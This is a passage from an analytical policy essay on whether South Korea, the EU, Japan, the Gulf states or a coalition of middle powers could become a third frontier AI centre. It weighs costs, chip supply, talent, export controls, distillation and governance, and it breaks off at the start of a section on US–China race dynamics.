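| Aim | Frontier models, with an emphasis on reliability | A complete frontier developer | Industrial AI, and enough capacity to withstand a cut-off |
| What members share | Chips, researchers, data, initial training | Everything, in one company | Major training runs, some research, chips, energy, testing, datasets |
| First members | Left open | EU, Canada, Australia | Japan, South Korea, Europe |
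| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | $500 billion over four years | Several hundred billion dollars over several years |

Brookings' proposal has fairly modest aims but would be expensive. Members would keep national control of applications and could keep using American suppliers and Chinese open-weight models. They would start with a joint project around Japan's Noetra and sell to power grids, hospitals, railways and ports, where regulators may refuse Chinese equipment regardless of price. Brookings admits that the most likely sources of public money could provide only tens of billions.

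It proposes using government purchasing to fill part of the gap. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and 1% of that, about €20 billion, would be twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. A company with guaranteed orders can borrow against them. But governments would be promising to buy products that don't exist yet, and a project that succeeded on these terms would supply good industrial systems but might not create a third centre of frontier AI.

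### Whether the members have enough chips

Abecassis and colleagues count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries, which gives the other G7 countries about 6% of the combined total. That total is about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI puts the world's at 17.1 million. The shares are more useful than the totals because the count includes only known clusters, which hold only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI's newer estimate puts 18% of compute outside the two leading countries, but that includes the Gulf, Malaysia and many sites that American companies own. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only around 5% in 2031 on current trends.

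The blueprint relied mainly on computing power that did not yet exist, including five European gigafactories with over 100,000 chips each by 2027. A year later, the EU has not chosen any sites, and gigafactories of that size are unlikely before 2029. Most of the chips Abecassis and colleagues were counting on will therefore arrive at least two years late, if governments and investors pay for them at all.

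The blueprint's cost estimates are also outdated. It projected that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion and then $6.6 billion. It based these figures on past growth rates, a method it warned was unreliable. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, so five months' rent exceeds the blueprint's 2026 projection for the leading cluster. The projections also leave out salaries and cover only one run and one cluster at a time, although a laboratory needs many experiments for each model it releases.

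Still, pooled machines could train one very large model, as the blueprint claims. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 GPUs, could reach SB 53's threshold in about four months if its scientific users gave it up. Keeping pace afterwards would be harder, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably take much more investment.

Leicht's estimate starts from what one leading American laboratory plans to install. He thinks the project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. The EU's seven gigafactories would have at least 600,000 processors in total in their second phase, a fifth as many. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's AI compute in May 2026 at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If each Blackwell chip does the work of two or three H100s, Leicht's 3 million are equal to 30% to 45% of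 that total. Leicht says that his figures could be far off but that he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

| Item in Leicht's budget | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing companies' teams and technology | $25 billion |
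| Renting or taking over computing power at the start | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

The EU could afford this alone, since $125 billion a year is well under 1% of its GDP. Its institutions and member states have so far offered at most €10 billion for gigafactories. Leicht told 80,000 Hours in June that every six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips were getting scarcer and the leaders were pulling ahead. At that rate, the project would now cost about $600 billion.

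### Whether the researchers would come

Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and conclude that bridge powers could "call home" many of them. According to a note, the sample was the 100 most-cited people on Google Scholar with the label "machine learning".

That count is very generous. It includes an Indian-born engineer at Google in California because of where they were born, and an American at a London university because of where they work. It also includes people from Russia and Iran, countries nobody expects to join. Lifetime citations also favour people who wrote influential papers long ago, while a frontier laboratory mainly needs people who have recently managed very large training runs. The figure shows that the field is international, but it is almost no help in estimating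 how many of these people would move.

Leicht wants the project to recruit about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff, mostly from leading laboratories. The 3,000 would cost $40 billion, or more than $3 million each per year, because the project would have to compensate them in cash for the shares they gave up. The recruits would also bring know-how that their old employers do not publish. Leicht expects them to bring less of it as laboratories share less information between their own teams and leave more of the work to AI agents.

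Models now do much of the coding at AI laboratories, and the project would at first have none of its own. It would have to buy access to coding agents from American companies, which could refuse to help a competitor, or use weaker open-weight agents.

### Sharing the initial training

The members could save money through what Abecassis and colleagues call pooled pre-training. They would do the initial training on text together, and companies in each country would then train the result further for their own uses. The members could spread the shared work across several sites using federated learning. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data, and the sites regularly combine the changes to their copies without moving the data. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on this method.

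Training a model across several countries is less efficient than training it in one place, because chips in the same building can exchange results far more often. Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrated clusters will keep some advantage, and there has been little progress on distributed training at frontier scale since they wrote. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* describes an attempt to spread training over many institutions, including India's BharatGen and Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI. Around 30 people met in Paris in May, and the organisers then published a planning report.

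Sharing only the initial training is also worth less than it was in 2025. A country that wants a base model to adapt can download a good Chinese one, and Leicht says training at later stages has become much more expensive. If members shared only the initial stage, each would have to pay for the later ones alone. To save the most money, they would have to share nearly all the research, which would again amount to a single laboratory.

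### The bet on reliable AI

Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to specialise in AI that customers can trust, and don't think it has to copy the American laboratories. Industries such as health care need control over their tools before they use them widely, and bridge powers have strong courts and data-protection laws. Reliability might also improve through new methods, which would matter more than the number of chips.

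Businesses have not waited for this. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August 2026. The June suspension did strengthen the part of the argument about control, because it gave foreign customers a reason to pay for a supplier that Washington cannot switch off. But an open-weight model can also give them that protection.

Leicht thinks new research approaches are worth a small bet, but that a developer with plenty of chips and talent would probably find any better method first. The main reply is that the leading companies may not be looking very hard. The International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites a RAND analysis to this effect in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. Its *CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory with trustworthy AI as its core mission and a budget of €30–35 billion over three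 years. Per year, that is about a tenth of Leicht's figure. Such a laboratory could do valuable work even if its models never led the field, but it would be a third centre only if reliability turned out to need much less compute.

### Who would join, and who might leave

KAIST, a South Korean university that helped write the blueprint, lists South Korea, Canada, Britain, Germany and Singapore as examples of bridge powers. Leicht would like most of the rich democracies to take part, but he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they still get on well enough with Washington to hope for access on their own. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia, perhaps with New Zealand. Canada already has a technology alliance with Germany, but the alliance has no budget for a frontier model.

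There is some sign of the same division in diplomacy. In the autumn, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Canada and Australia signed but Britain did not, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Signing a statement takes little commitment, so this is only weak evidence of a division.

Leicht expects the coalition to lose South Korea, which makes the memory that Nvidia needs; Japan, which makes chip materials and equipment; and Britain, which has the researchers. Leicht wants the coalition to threaten to withhold such supplies if Washington blocks its chip purchases. Without Japan and South Korea, that threat would depend mostly on the Dutch company ASML.

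Members might also leave later. The United States could offer one of them guaranteed access to its best models, some large data centres and an exemption from export controls. By accepting, that government would get a frontier model immediately, instead of possibly getting one in two years. The remaining members would then have to pay more for a project that was less likely to succeed, so the next American offer would look better to them. Washington could add pressure through trade, intelligence sharing or its Pax Silica initiative. It would need to persuade only one or two members to leave, and governments that foresee this have less reason to join.

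To discourage members from leaving, Leicht would make them hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure on the first day, in a form they cannot take back, so that leaving would save them nothing. Members that left early would also lose their stake in the company. But a government might still leave if it valued American access more than its stake. The initial payment also does not oblige members to cover later cost increases, or the Netherlands to stop ASML's exports when the coalition asks. Fewer governments will accept the commitment if it is made stricter.

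Brookings proposes nearly the opposite. Members would get access in return for their contributions and could still make their own deals with American or Chinese companies, as long as these did not divert shared assets or weaken the group's security. Members would then have less reason to leave for an American offer, though those with a good outside deal might contribute as little as possible.

Free copies would also weaken the incentive to pay. The Taipei Times (2025) carried a proposal for an "Airbus for AI" that would give away its base models, so any country could have them without joining. Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether members should license the model, run it centrally or publish it.

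#### A plan, or proof that no plan would work

Leicht says his essay can be read either as a plan that governments should follow if they find the will, or as a *reductio ad absurdum*, with requirements so extreme that they prove nobody could meet them. He predicts that the project will not happen. He would rather see allies supply what they are good at to an American-led industry and trade data-centre capacity for access to models. He told 80,000 Hours that he would favour the project if Washington blocked such deals and governments became willing to pay.

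guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, objects that this leaves out a cheaper step. Middle powers could first form a coalition only to bargain for access, using the parts of the chip supply chain they control. The United States could break up this group in the same way, but the members would find out without spending $500 billion. If it held together, they could use it to build a laboratory later. This seems a sensible way to test the defection problem. The drawback is delay, since a two-year trial would add $400 billion to the price if Leicht is right about how fast it rises.

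Another compromise is a shared open model "one or two steps behind the frontier". Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends this to keep the market competitive. Leicht thinks such a model would be useless when it matters. If Washington restricts access to the best models, the shared model would be too weak, and its developers could no longer learn from the best ones. If Washington keeps access open, Leicht argues, importing is cheaper. June's events fall between these cases, because a slightly weaker model would have served most users until access returned. However, Chinese developers already offer such a model for free.

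The countries could also avoid the defection problem by including the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a US-led partnership with allies for frontier training. The allies would get a share in a frontier model, but the project would not create a third centre because the United States would lead it.

### What CERN and Airbus can teach

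Supporters of a joint project usually point to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, or the aircraft maker Airbus as a model. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found that people use the phrase "CERN for AI" for five different concepts.

| | CERN | Airbus | Leicht's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member states, roughly in proportion to national income | At first the partner companies, with repayable government loans | Mainly governments |
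| Who decides | A council in which each state has one vote | At first the partner companies together, later a single company | A few founders, who deal with one envoy per government |
| First major result | A leading accelerator in 1959, five years after CERN's founding | First passenger service in 1974, five years after the Franco-German agreement | A frontier model about two years after launch |

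CERN's 1959 accelerator was the most powerful in the world until an American machine overtook it the following year. This hardly mattered, because physicists went on using CERN's machine for decades. An AI model that loses its lead after eight months, however, loses most of its value as a frontier model. CERN's later projects took longer to build. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beams circulated in 2008.

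CERN also publishes its results and does not compete for customers, so its members rarely need to argue about who gets access. A frontier laboratory would have trade secrets, military uses and competitors.

Airbus is a closer match because it built a product to compete with established American companies. It also lost a member early, when Britain withdrew in 1969 after Rolls-Royce had shifted its focus to an engine for an American airliner. France and West Germany carried on, a British company kept making the wings, and Britain paid to rejoin ten years later. One departure therefore need not end a joint project if the remaining members can pay and the departing country's supplier stays. Relying on the United States for a critical part need not end it either, since the first Airbus flew with American engines, although Washington did not regard those engines as it now regards Nvidia's best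 chips.

The biggest difference between Airbus and a joint AI project is time. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, three decades after its first flight. Aircraft models sell for many years, so a late one could still earn back its cost. An AI developer five years behind would have nothing worth selling. Partners can also build an aircraft's wings, fuselage and tail in different countries, while a training run works best in one place.

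Brookings compares two European projects, Airbus and Gaia-X. Gaia-X, a cloud initiative, spent years on standards and pilot projects but produced no rival to the American providers. Airbus had capital, customers with firm orders and a company responsible for delivering the aircraft, whereas Gaia-X had only an association and little money. Leicht agrees that a joint AI project by middle powers should be a company, run almost exactly like an existing frontier laboratory.

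### Running the project

Every government that pays will want some of the buildings. CERN's founders chose Switzerland partly for its neutrality, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, but an AI project would have to choose sites mainly by how soon they can get power. Opening 5 gigawatts of data centres a year late would cost more than $25 billion over their life, at the rate the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates for American sites. Abecassis and colleagues recommend only a few core facilities, so some members would not get one. Those countries could instead get offices, or smaller data centres that run the finished model.

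The model's weights are harder to share safely. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Each government with a copy is another target for spies, and a member that left could keep its copy. The International Center for Future Generations suggests tiers of security and access, with the strictest rules for the most sensitive work. But if only the host country had the weights, it could cut off the other members, as Washington cut off foreigners in June. Running the model at two or three heavily guarded sites in different countries would be a reasonable compromise.

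Voting is awkward because the likely members' economies differ so much in size. The EU's is more than four times as large as those of Canada and Australia combined. Allocating votes in proportion to funding would let the EU decide everything, while giving each member one vote would let Canada and Australia outvote the EU on how to spend mostly European money. Brookings proposes requiring a supermajority for major allocations, so that no member can dominate or block the rest, and leaving technical decisions to professionals.

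A board of governments could still be too slow. The EU took almost a year and a half to go from announcing its gigafactories to opening a tender, long enough for several generations of models to be released. Leicht proposes that each country appoint a "project czar", a senior official who explains the project to the government and the government's firm demands to the people running the project. This might save a lot of meetings, but it would work only if the czars could commit their governments, and in some countries such commitments would still need a vote in parliament.

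None of the three proposals settles who may stop a training run. A government might want to stop one because tests showed that the model could help people build weapons, or because an election had changed the government's policy. The laboratory's director could act fastest but would have a strong interest in continuing. If every member had a veto, the United States could halt the project by persuading just one of them to use it. Requiring a supermajority would protect against that, but the members might not vote in time. The host government could in practice cut the power, regardless of the treaty's terms.

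One solution would be to let any two members, or the head of safety testing, order a two-week pause that only a supermajority could extend. If the project wrote off its chips and data centres over four years, leaving them all idle would cost about $200 million a day, or nearly $3 billion for the two weeks. The members would have to agree in advance to pay that for what might be a false alarm.

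## How the candidates compare and what holds them all back

No candidate meets all four tests of a third centre, and the candidates fall short in different ways. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the training compute behind the models on Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

| Candidate | Trains at the frontier | In each generation | Decides at home | Could survive a cut-off | Chips for its own models | Money in sight |
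|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No, Motif 3 had three quarters of the top score | Funded for one generation of chips | Yes | Doubtful, but makes most AI memory | 10,000 Rubin GPUs from 2027 | about $7 billion, half of it private |
| France and the EU | No, Mistral is over half a year behind | Mistral does, but behind the frontier | Yes | Doubtful, but has ASML | 13,800 financed by Mistral, gigafactories undecided | €3 billion at Mistral, up to €10 billion public |
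| United Arab Emirates | No, K2 Horizon is level with Motif 3 | Could afford to | Yes, for K2 Horizon | No | Undisclosed, most new chips are for customers | Ample |
| Japan | No, its large model is still to come | Planned to fiscal 2030, with funding reviewed each year | Yes | Doubtful, but makes chip materials | 27,500 Rubin GPUs from June 2028 | about $2.4 billion public, perhaps $6 billion by fiscal 2030 |
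| India | No | No | Yes | No | 45,000 GPUs, shared by many users | about $1.1 billion public |
| Britain | Only at DeepMind | Only at DeepMind | No, Google decides | No | Public money for about 24,000 | £1.6 billion public |
| Canada | No | No | Yes | No | Money for about 18,000 | about $1.1 billion |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | Has no leading model yet | No | about 12,000, for renting out | Ample |
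| Israel | No | No | Partly, foreigners own many laboratories | No | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Joint project | Does not exist yet | If members stay | Jointly | Perhaps, if the chip suppliers join | 3 million in Leicht's plan | $500 billion needed, none committed |

South Korea probably has the best chance of passing the tests by about 2030, though still a small one. Its parliament has approved the money, a single ministry can direct it, and Motif showed how much a Korean team can do with very few chips. The EU is a close second. It could outspend South Korea many times over, and Mistral already has large customers, but the governments paying for the gigafactories would have to let one company use most of them. If they agreed, and the EU's next budget paid for the second phase, the EU would have the best chance.

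The Emirates is third. It could have enough chips for a frontier training run sooner than any other country on the list, but it needs Washington's approval for them and has recruited most of its expertise abroad. Japan is fourth because its cluster, though larger than South Korea's will be, doesn't open until 2028 and is mainly for robotics.

The order of the rest matters less because none of their governments is seriously trying to build frontier AI. India might come fifth, since Sarvam plans a large general-purpose model, and Britain sixth, since its researchers could staff a laboratory if someone funded it. A joint project on the scale Leicht describes would be stronger than any national programme, but it is much less likely to happen.

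### Where BCG's ranking differs

The consulting firm BCG (2026) ranks the EU first among the middle powers and describes South Korea and Britain as economies with narrower strengths. It uses 19 indicators, grouped under capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. On most of them, the highest value in the data set scores 1 and other countries score in proportion. BCG averages the indicators within each group. It uses national totals rather than figures per head because it thinks competition in supplying AI depends largely on scale.

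That favours the EU, whose total combines 27 countries' resources as if one government could direct them. The compute score is also rather odd because it averages data-centre capacity of every kind with formal access to leading chips. Unrestricted countries get 1 for access, and the most restricted get 0.5. BCG gives capacities of 50 gigawatts for the United States, 31 for China and 12 for the EU. If China has the lowest access score, the EU gets about 0.62 for compute and China 0.56, although China has more than twice the EU's capacity and makes some of its own chips. A country with no data centres would get 0.5 if it could buy chips freely.

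Much of the disagreement arises because BCG discusses only South Korea's memory chips and leaves out its frontier programme. Some other evidence also supports placing South Korea higher. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, counts nine notable language models from South Korea in 2025, six from Europe and two from Britain, though that list, also from Epoch AI, includes models far from the frontier.

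The two rankings are closer on Japan. BCG thinks Japan is "buying a seat at America's table" and notes that SoftBank has invested more than $60 billion in OpenAI. That is about 25 times the initial public funding for Noetra's project, and ten times the most that the government plans to spend on it over five years. BCG's ranking might also prove right if catching up takes until the late 2030s, because the size of an economy will then matter more than a head start of a year or two.

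### How much training the planned chips allow

Four numbers determine how much computation goes into a model:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Mistral used about 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips for two months to train Large 4, according to Yeniçağ's *Fransız yapay zekâ devi sınırları zorluyor*. Each can perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Assuming 40% utilisation and 60 days of 86,400 seconds,

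4,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is a fifth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

The estimate is probably too high. It would correspond to about 70 trillion tokens by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, four times as many tokens as K2 Horizon's developers used. Either the chips ran well below 40% of their peak speed, or much of the work was later training in which the model practised tasks.

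The same formula gives a rough idea of what South Korea and Japan could do with their Rubin GPUs. The research firm IDC's estimate for Noetra's cluster implies that each Rubin GPU matches at least six H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. If the ratio is the same in 16-bit arithmetic, each performs about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Training run | Chips | Days | Operations | Multiple of SB 53's threshold |
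|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 4,000 Grace Blackwell | 60 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 |
| South Korea's frontier programme | 10,000 Rubin | 90 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 |
| Noetra's cluster | 27,500 Rubin | 90 | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 |

South Korea would reach the threshold in about seven weeks and Noetra in two and a half. But newer chips have improved most at low precision, so their 16-bit speed may be lower than these estimates assume. If it were only 4 × 10¹⁵, both runs would take 50% longer.

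Grok 4, released in 2025, had the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. Noetra could therefore match in late 2028 what xAI did three years earlier. The gap may be wider, because most leading developers no longer publish the size of their training runs. Passing SB 53's threshold will soon be common. Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

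Counting only the chips needed for a single training run also makes the candidates look closer to the frontier than they are, since a laboratory needs chips for experiments and customers too. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to You's estimates. South Korea's 10,000 Rubin GPUs are equivalent to roughly 60,000 H100s. OhmyNews' *'2조' 규모 AI GPU 사업자로 네이버클라우드·삼성SDS·엘리스그룹 선정* reports that the government is buying another 9,704 GPUs this year, some Rubin and some the older B300, and has reserved about two thirds of them for national projects and research. Even if the frontier programme got all of the reserved chips as well, it would have slightly less compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

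South Korea's actual target, matching the best Chinese open models, looks more feasible. Mistral's Pierre Stock says the company's Chinese competitors use two to three times as many chips as Mistral did, which would be 8,000 to 12,000, according to Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4, il modello AI*. If those chips are about as fast as Mistral's, South Korea's new cluster would have at least twice their computing power. But Stock is guessing about rivals, and they will have more chips by 2027.

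South Korea's money might also buy more GPUs than planned. TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* cites industry estimates of $5–7 million for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, or $70,000–97,000 per GPU. South Korea has budgeted about $285,000 per GPU. Networking, cooling and rising memory prices may account for much of the difference, but if they don't, the programme could afford considerably more than 10,000 GPUs.

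### Everyone needs the same American designs

Every cluster in that table uses Nvidia chips. A country could in principle design its own accelerator, as Japan's Preferred Networks has done, but it would need scarce parts that American designers have already bought. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three of these parts. TSMC makes the logic chips, which do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data. TSMC also packages the two together.

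A newcomer might get some advanced logic capacity, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's supply in 2024 and 2025. But these four companies take 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging and bought nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. The memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Of the candidates, only South Korea could plausibly get around it, by persuading its memory makers to supply Korean chip designers first.

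American export controls reach these chips in two ways. Nvidia and the other designers are American companies, so the licensing rules apply to them directly. The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American equipment or software, and TSMC uses both. A rule written in Washington in November could therefore make factories in Taiwan and South Korea pause shipments to Chinese companies.

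The list of restricted countries can change quickly. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the researcher Lennart Heim says the controls first applied to China, Russia and countries under arms embargoes, and that Washington added others in 2023, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule, which would also have limited sales to India, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned the rule might push such countries towards Chinese technology. The Trump administration withdrew the rule. A government planning a five-year AI programme therefore can't assume the rules it starts under will still apply when it needs its second generation of chips.

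Huawei is the obvious alternative, but it has little to sell. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese companies cannot produce in volume because of controls on chip-making equipment. The institute was writing about selling Nvidia chips to China, but the same limit affects anyone hoping to buy Huawei's.

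### What happened to Russia

Russia has strong mathematicians, two large technology companies that train their own models, and a home market that sanctions have largely cleared of Western competitors. Yandex's browser, which includes an AI assistant, has 71 million monthly users, according to a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026). But Russia lacks chips. *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*, Bryanski's November report for Reuters, says that US sanctions over the war in Ukraine have stopped Russia from importing the American chips it needs for training, and that its supercomputers date from before the war.

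Russian companies have tried most of the ways around this:

- **Smuggling and resale.** Imports of GPU servers without the manufacturers' consent have fallen sharply from several thousand, according to figures in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026).
- **Chinese chips.** German Gref, who runs the state-controlled bank Sberbank, went to Beijing in May to ask for some. The talks were inconclusive, according to Bryanski's source. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* notes that Sberbank would be competing for Huawei's output with ByteDance, which has ordered $5.6 billion worth, as well as Alibaba and Tencent.
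- **Chips made at home.** Huxiu says Russian factories can mass-produce chips only with features of 90 to 180 nanometres. The goal for 2030 is 65 nanometres, which would still be about 25 years behind the leaders.
- **Data centres abroad.** A new decree lets companies use them if the security services agree. One reason is that Ukrainian drones have attacked data centres in Russia.

Gref says that Russian models are about six months behind Chinese ones, that Chinese models are six months behind American ones, and that Russia equals China in everything except computing power. He has an obvious interest in blaming the hardware. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that customers of Russia's main cloud platforms have increased their use of foreign models several-fold this year and mostly want Chinese ones such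 as Qwen and DeepSeek. That demand seems inconsistent with a gap of only six months, at least for the models Russian companies actually sell.

Russia lost researchers and investment as well as chips, so its case doesn't show the effect of losing chips alone. Better salaries and prospects were drawing its best AI scientists to America and Britain even when it could still buy chips. A democracy that fell out with Washington over AI would presumably keep its scientists and its access to capital for longer. But Russia does show that a country can keep training useful models on old chips and still have no realistic way to replace those chips, even with a friendly government in Beijing.

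### Could the suppliers threaten to stop supplying?

Several middle powers make things that American AI companies cannot do without. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-printing machines, Taiwan has TSMC's factories, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and materials used in chipmaking. South Korea has about 80% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, according to BCG. In theory, these countries could refuse to sell unless Washington guaranteed them GPUs or access to models.

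Memory offers the best leverage in a short dispute. Every accelerator needs it, and the manufacturers have no spare stock, so a Korean embargo would soon halt production of new GPUs. ASML's leverage would take much longer to work, because machines it has already delivered would keep printing chips. It could speed up the effect by withholding spare parts and engineers.

But a Korean embargo would also leave Korea without GPUs, since Nvidia couldn't finish the 10,000 that the government wants to buy or the much larger orders from SK Group and Naver. Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their best customers in the middle of a boom. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of the four American designers' spending on components, which totalled $52 billion for the year. Micron would take whatever business it could handle, with help from the American government.

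Washington could also retaliate. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML's best machines contain an American-made light source. The Dutch government controls what ASML exports, but so far it has used that power against China, largely at America's request.

One of these suppliers has restricted exports to another before. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and screens. Korean factories kept running, and their owners looked for other suppliers and helped Korean firms make the materials. Japan eased the restrictions in 2023. The threat was most useful to Japan before it acted, because the restrictions gave South Korean companies a reason to depend less on Japanese suppliers.

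South Korea could use this position more quietly by bargaining over new supply. According to Epoch AI, some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even the ASML machines inside them. South Korea could encourage SK Hynix to ask for guaranteed GPU deliveries as part of the price. This would help a Korean developer get chips that everybody wants, though it would not protect the developer from an American export ban. It would also cost SK Hynix far less than an embargo, so the company could follow through on it.

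### Catching up by copying

Followers need fewer chips than leaders partly because they can start from published methods, as Motif did with DeepSeek's. The saving is large, since leading companies spend a great deal of compute on experiments to find out which training methods work, as You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Distillation saves more. The follower gives a stronger model a huge number of questions and tasks, throws out the answers it can tell are wrong, and trains its own model to imitate the rest. Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon learned from Chinese models in roughly this way, which helps explain how it got as close as it did with a small fraction of the compute behind the best American models.

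Good methods can matter more than scale. Transformer reports that Grok 4's initial training used more data than any other model's, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked improvements its competitors had made. That is encouraging for a country with few chips, but less so for one that depends on published research, since the competitors had apparently kept those improvements to themselves.

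Distillation also delays the follower, which needs access to the stronger model before it can generate the data, train its own model and test it. Mistral's initial training for Large 4 took two months, and it spent another three weeks on reinforcement learning (training on tasks with a reward for success) between the preview and the final version. At this pace, even a follower that copied perfectly would release its model at least three or four months after the one it had learned from. The leader would probably be close to releasing another by then.

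American developers forbid customers to distil their models and try to detect those who do, so the safest models to distil are Chinese open-weight ones. These are already half a year behind the American models, and a country that relied on them would add its own delay to China's. Gref's estimate that Russia is half a year behind China and a year behind the United States fits this pattern.

A student model can overtake its teacher when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics or programming. The developer uses reinforcement learning, letting the model attempt each task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Mac4Ever's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) says that Large 4 went from 28% to 41% on a test of work in a computer terminal during those three weeks, one point ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. But Large 4 ranked only fifth among open-weight models on the general intelligence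 index. Generating all those attempts also takes a lot of compute, so a developer that wants to overtake its teachers needs the chips that distillation let it do without.

### Where the chips will be in 2031

Europe 2031, a scenario project, forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031. If current plans go ahead, a little under 70% of it will be in the United States, 15% in China, just over 5% in Europe and 11% elsewhere. Europe's share will peak at 8% in 2028, and France will have more than a third of the European total.

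The figure for the rest of the world looks slightly low. It is based partly on announced projects, including 4 gigawatts in South Korea, but in July South Korea announced 8.4 gigawatts by 2029. If all of that were built and went to AI, it would raise the figure by about one percentage point. China's 15% overstates its position because it is measured in gigawatts. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at 11.5% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents.

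In a more ambitious version, Europe reaches a 15% share, taken mostly from America. Chip factories are already producing nearly as much as they can, so Europe would have to get chips that would otherwise go elsewhere. Europe 2031 assumes Europe would do this partly by using its place in the supply chain and partly by persuading American AI companies to build there. The second method would raise Europe's share without giving any European developer more chips.

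These shares also cover whole regions, whereas a third centre needs one developer to control the chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI alone was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A European company with the same share in 2031 would need two or three times all the compute the forecast expects Europe to have, including in data centres that belong to Amazon and Microsoft. Chinese laboratories stay about half a year behind with a much smaller share than OpenAI's, so a country willing to accept the same lag could manage with far less.

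## Would a third developer make the race faster or less safe?

If South Korea, the European Union or a coalition got as close to the frontier as Chinese developers are now, the existing developers might speed up or become less careful. That depends partly on what they are competing for, which people who study Chinese AI policy disagree about.

### Are the United States and China racing at all?

In September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental tasks. They wrote that most of the government's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that the top leaders had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a large state project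 to build it. China's plans focused on getting businesses to use AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as an argument against regulation.

Official Chinese documents mostly fit this account. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The government also has not pooled the country's chips in one project, as a serious state attempt to build AGI would require.

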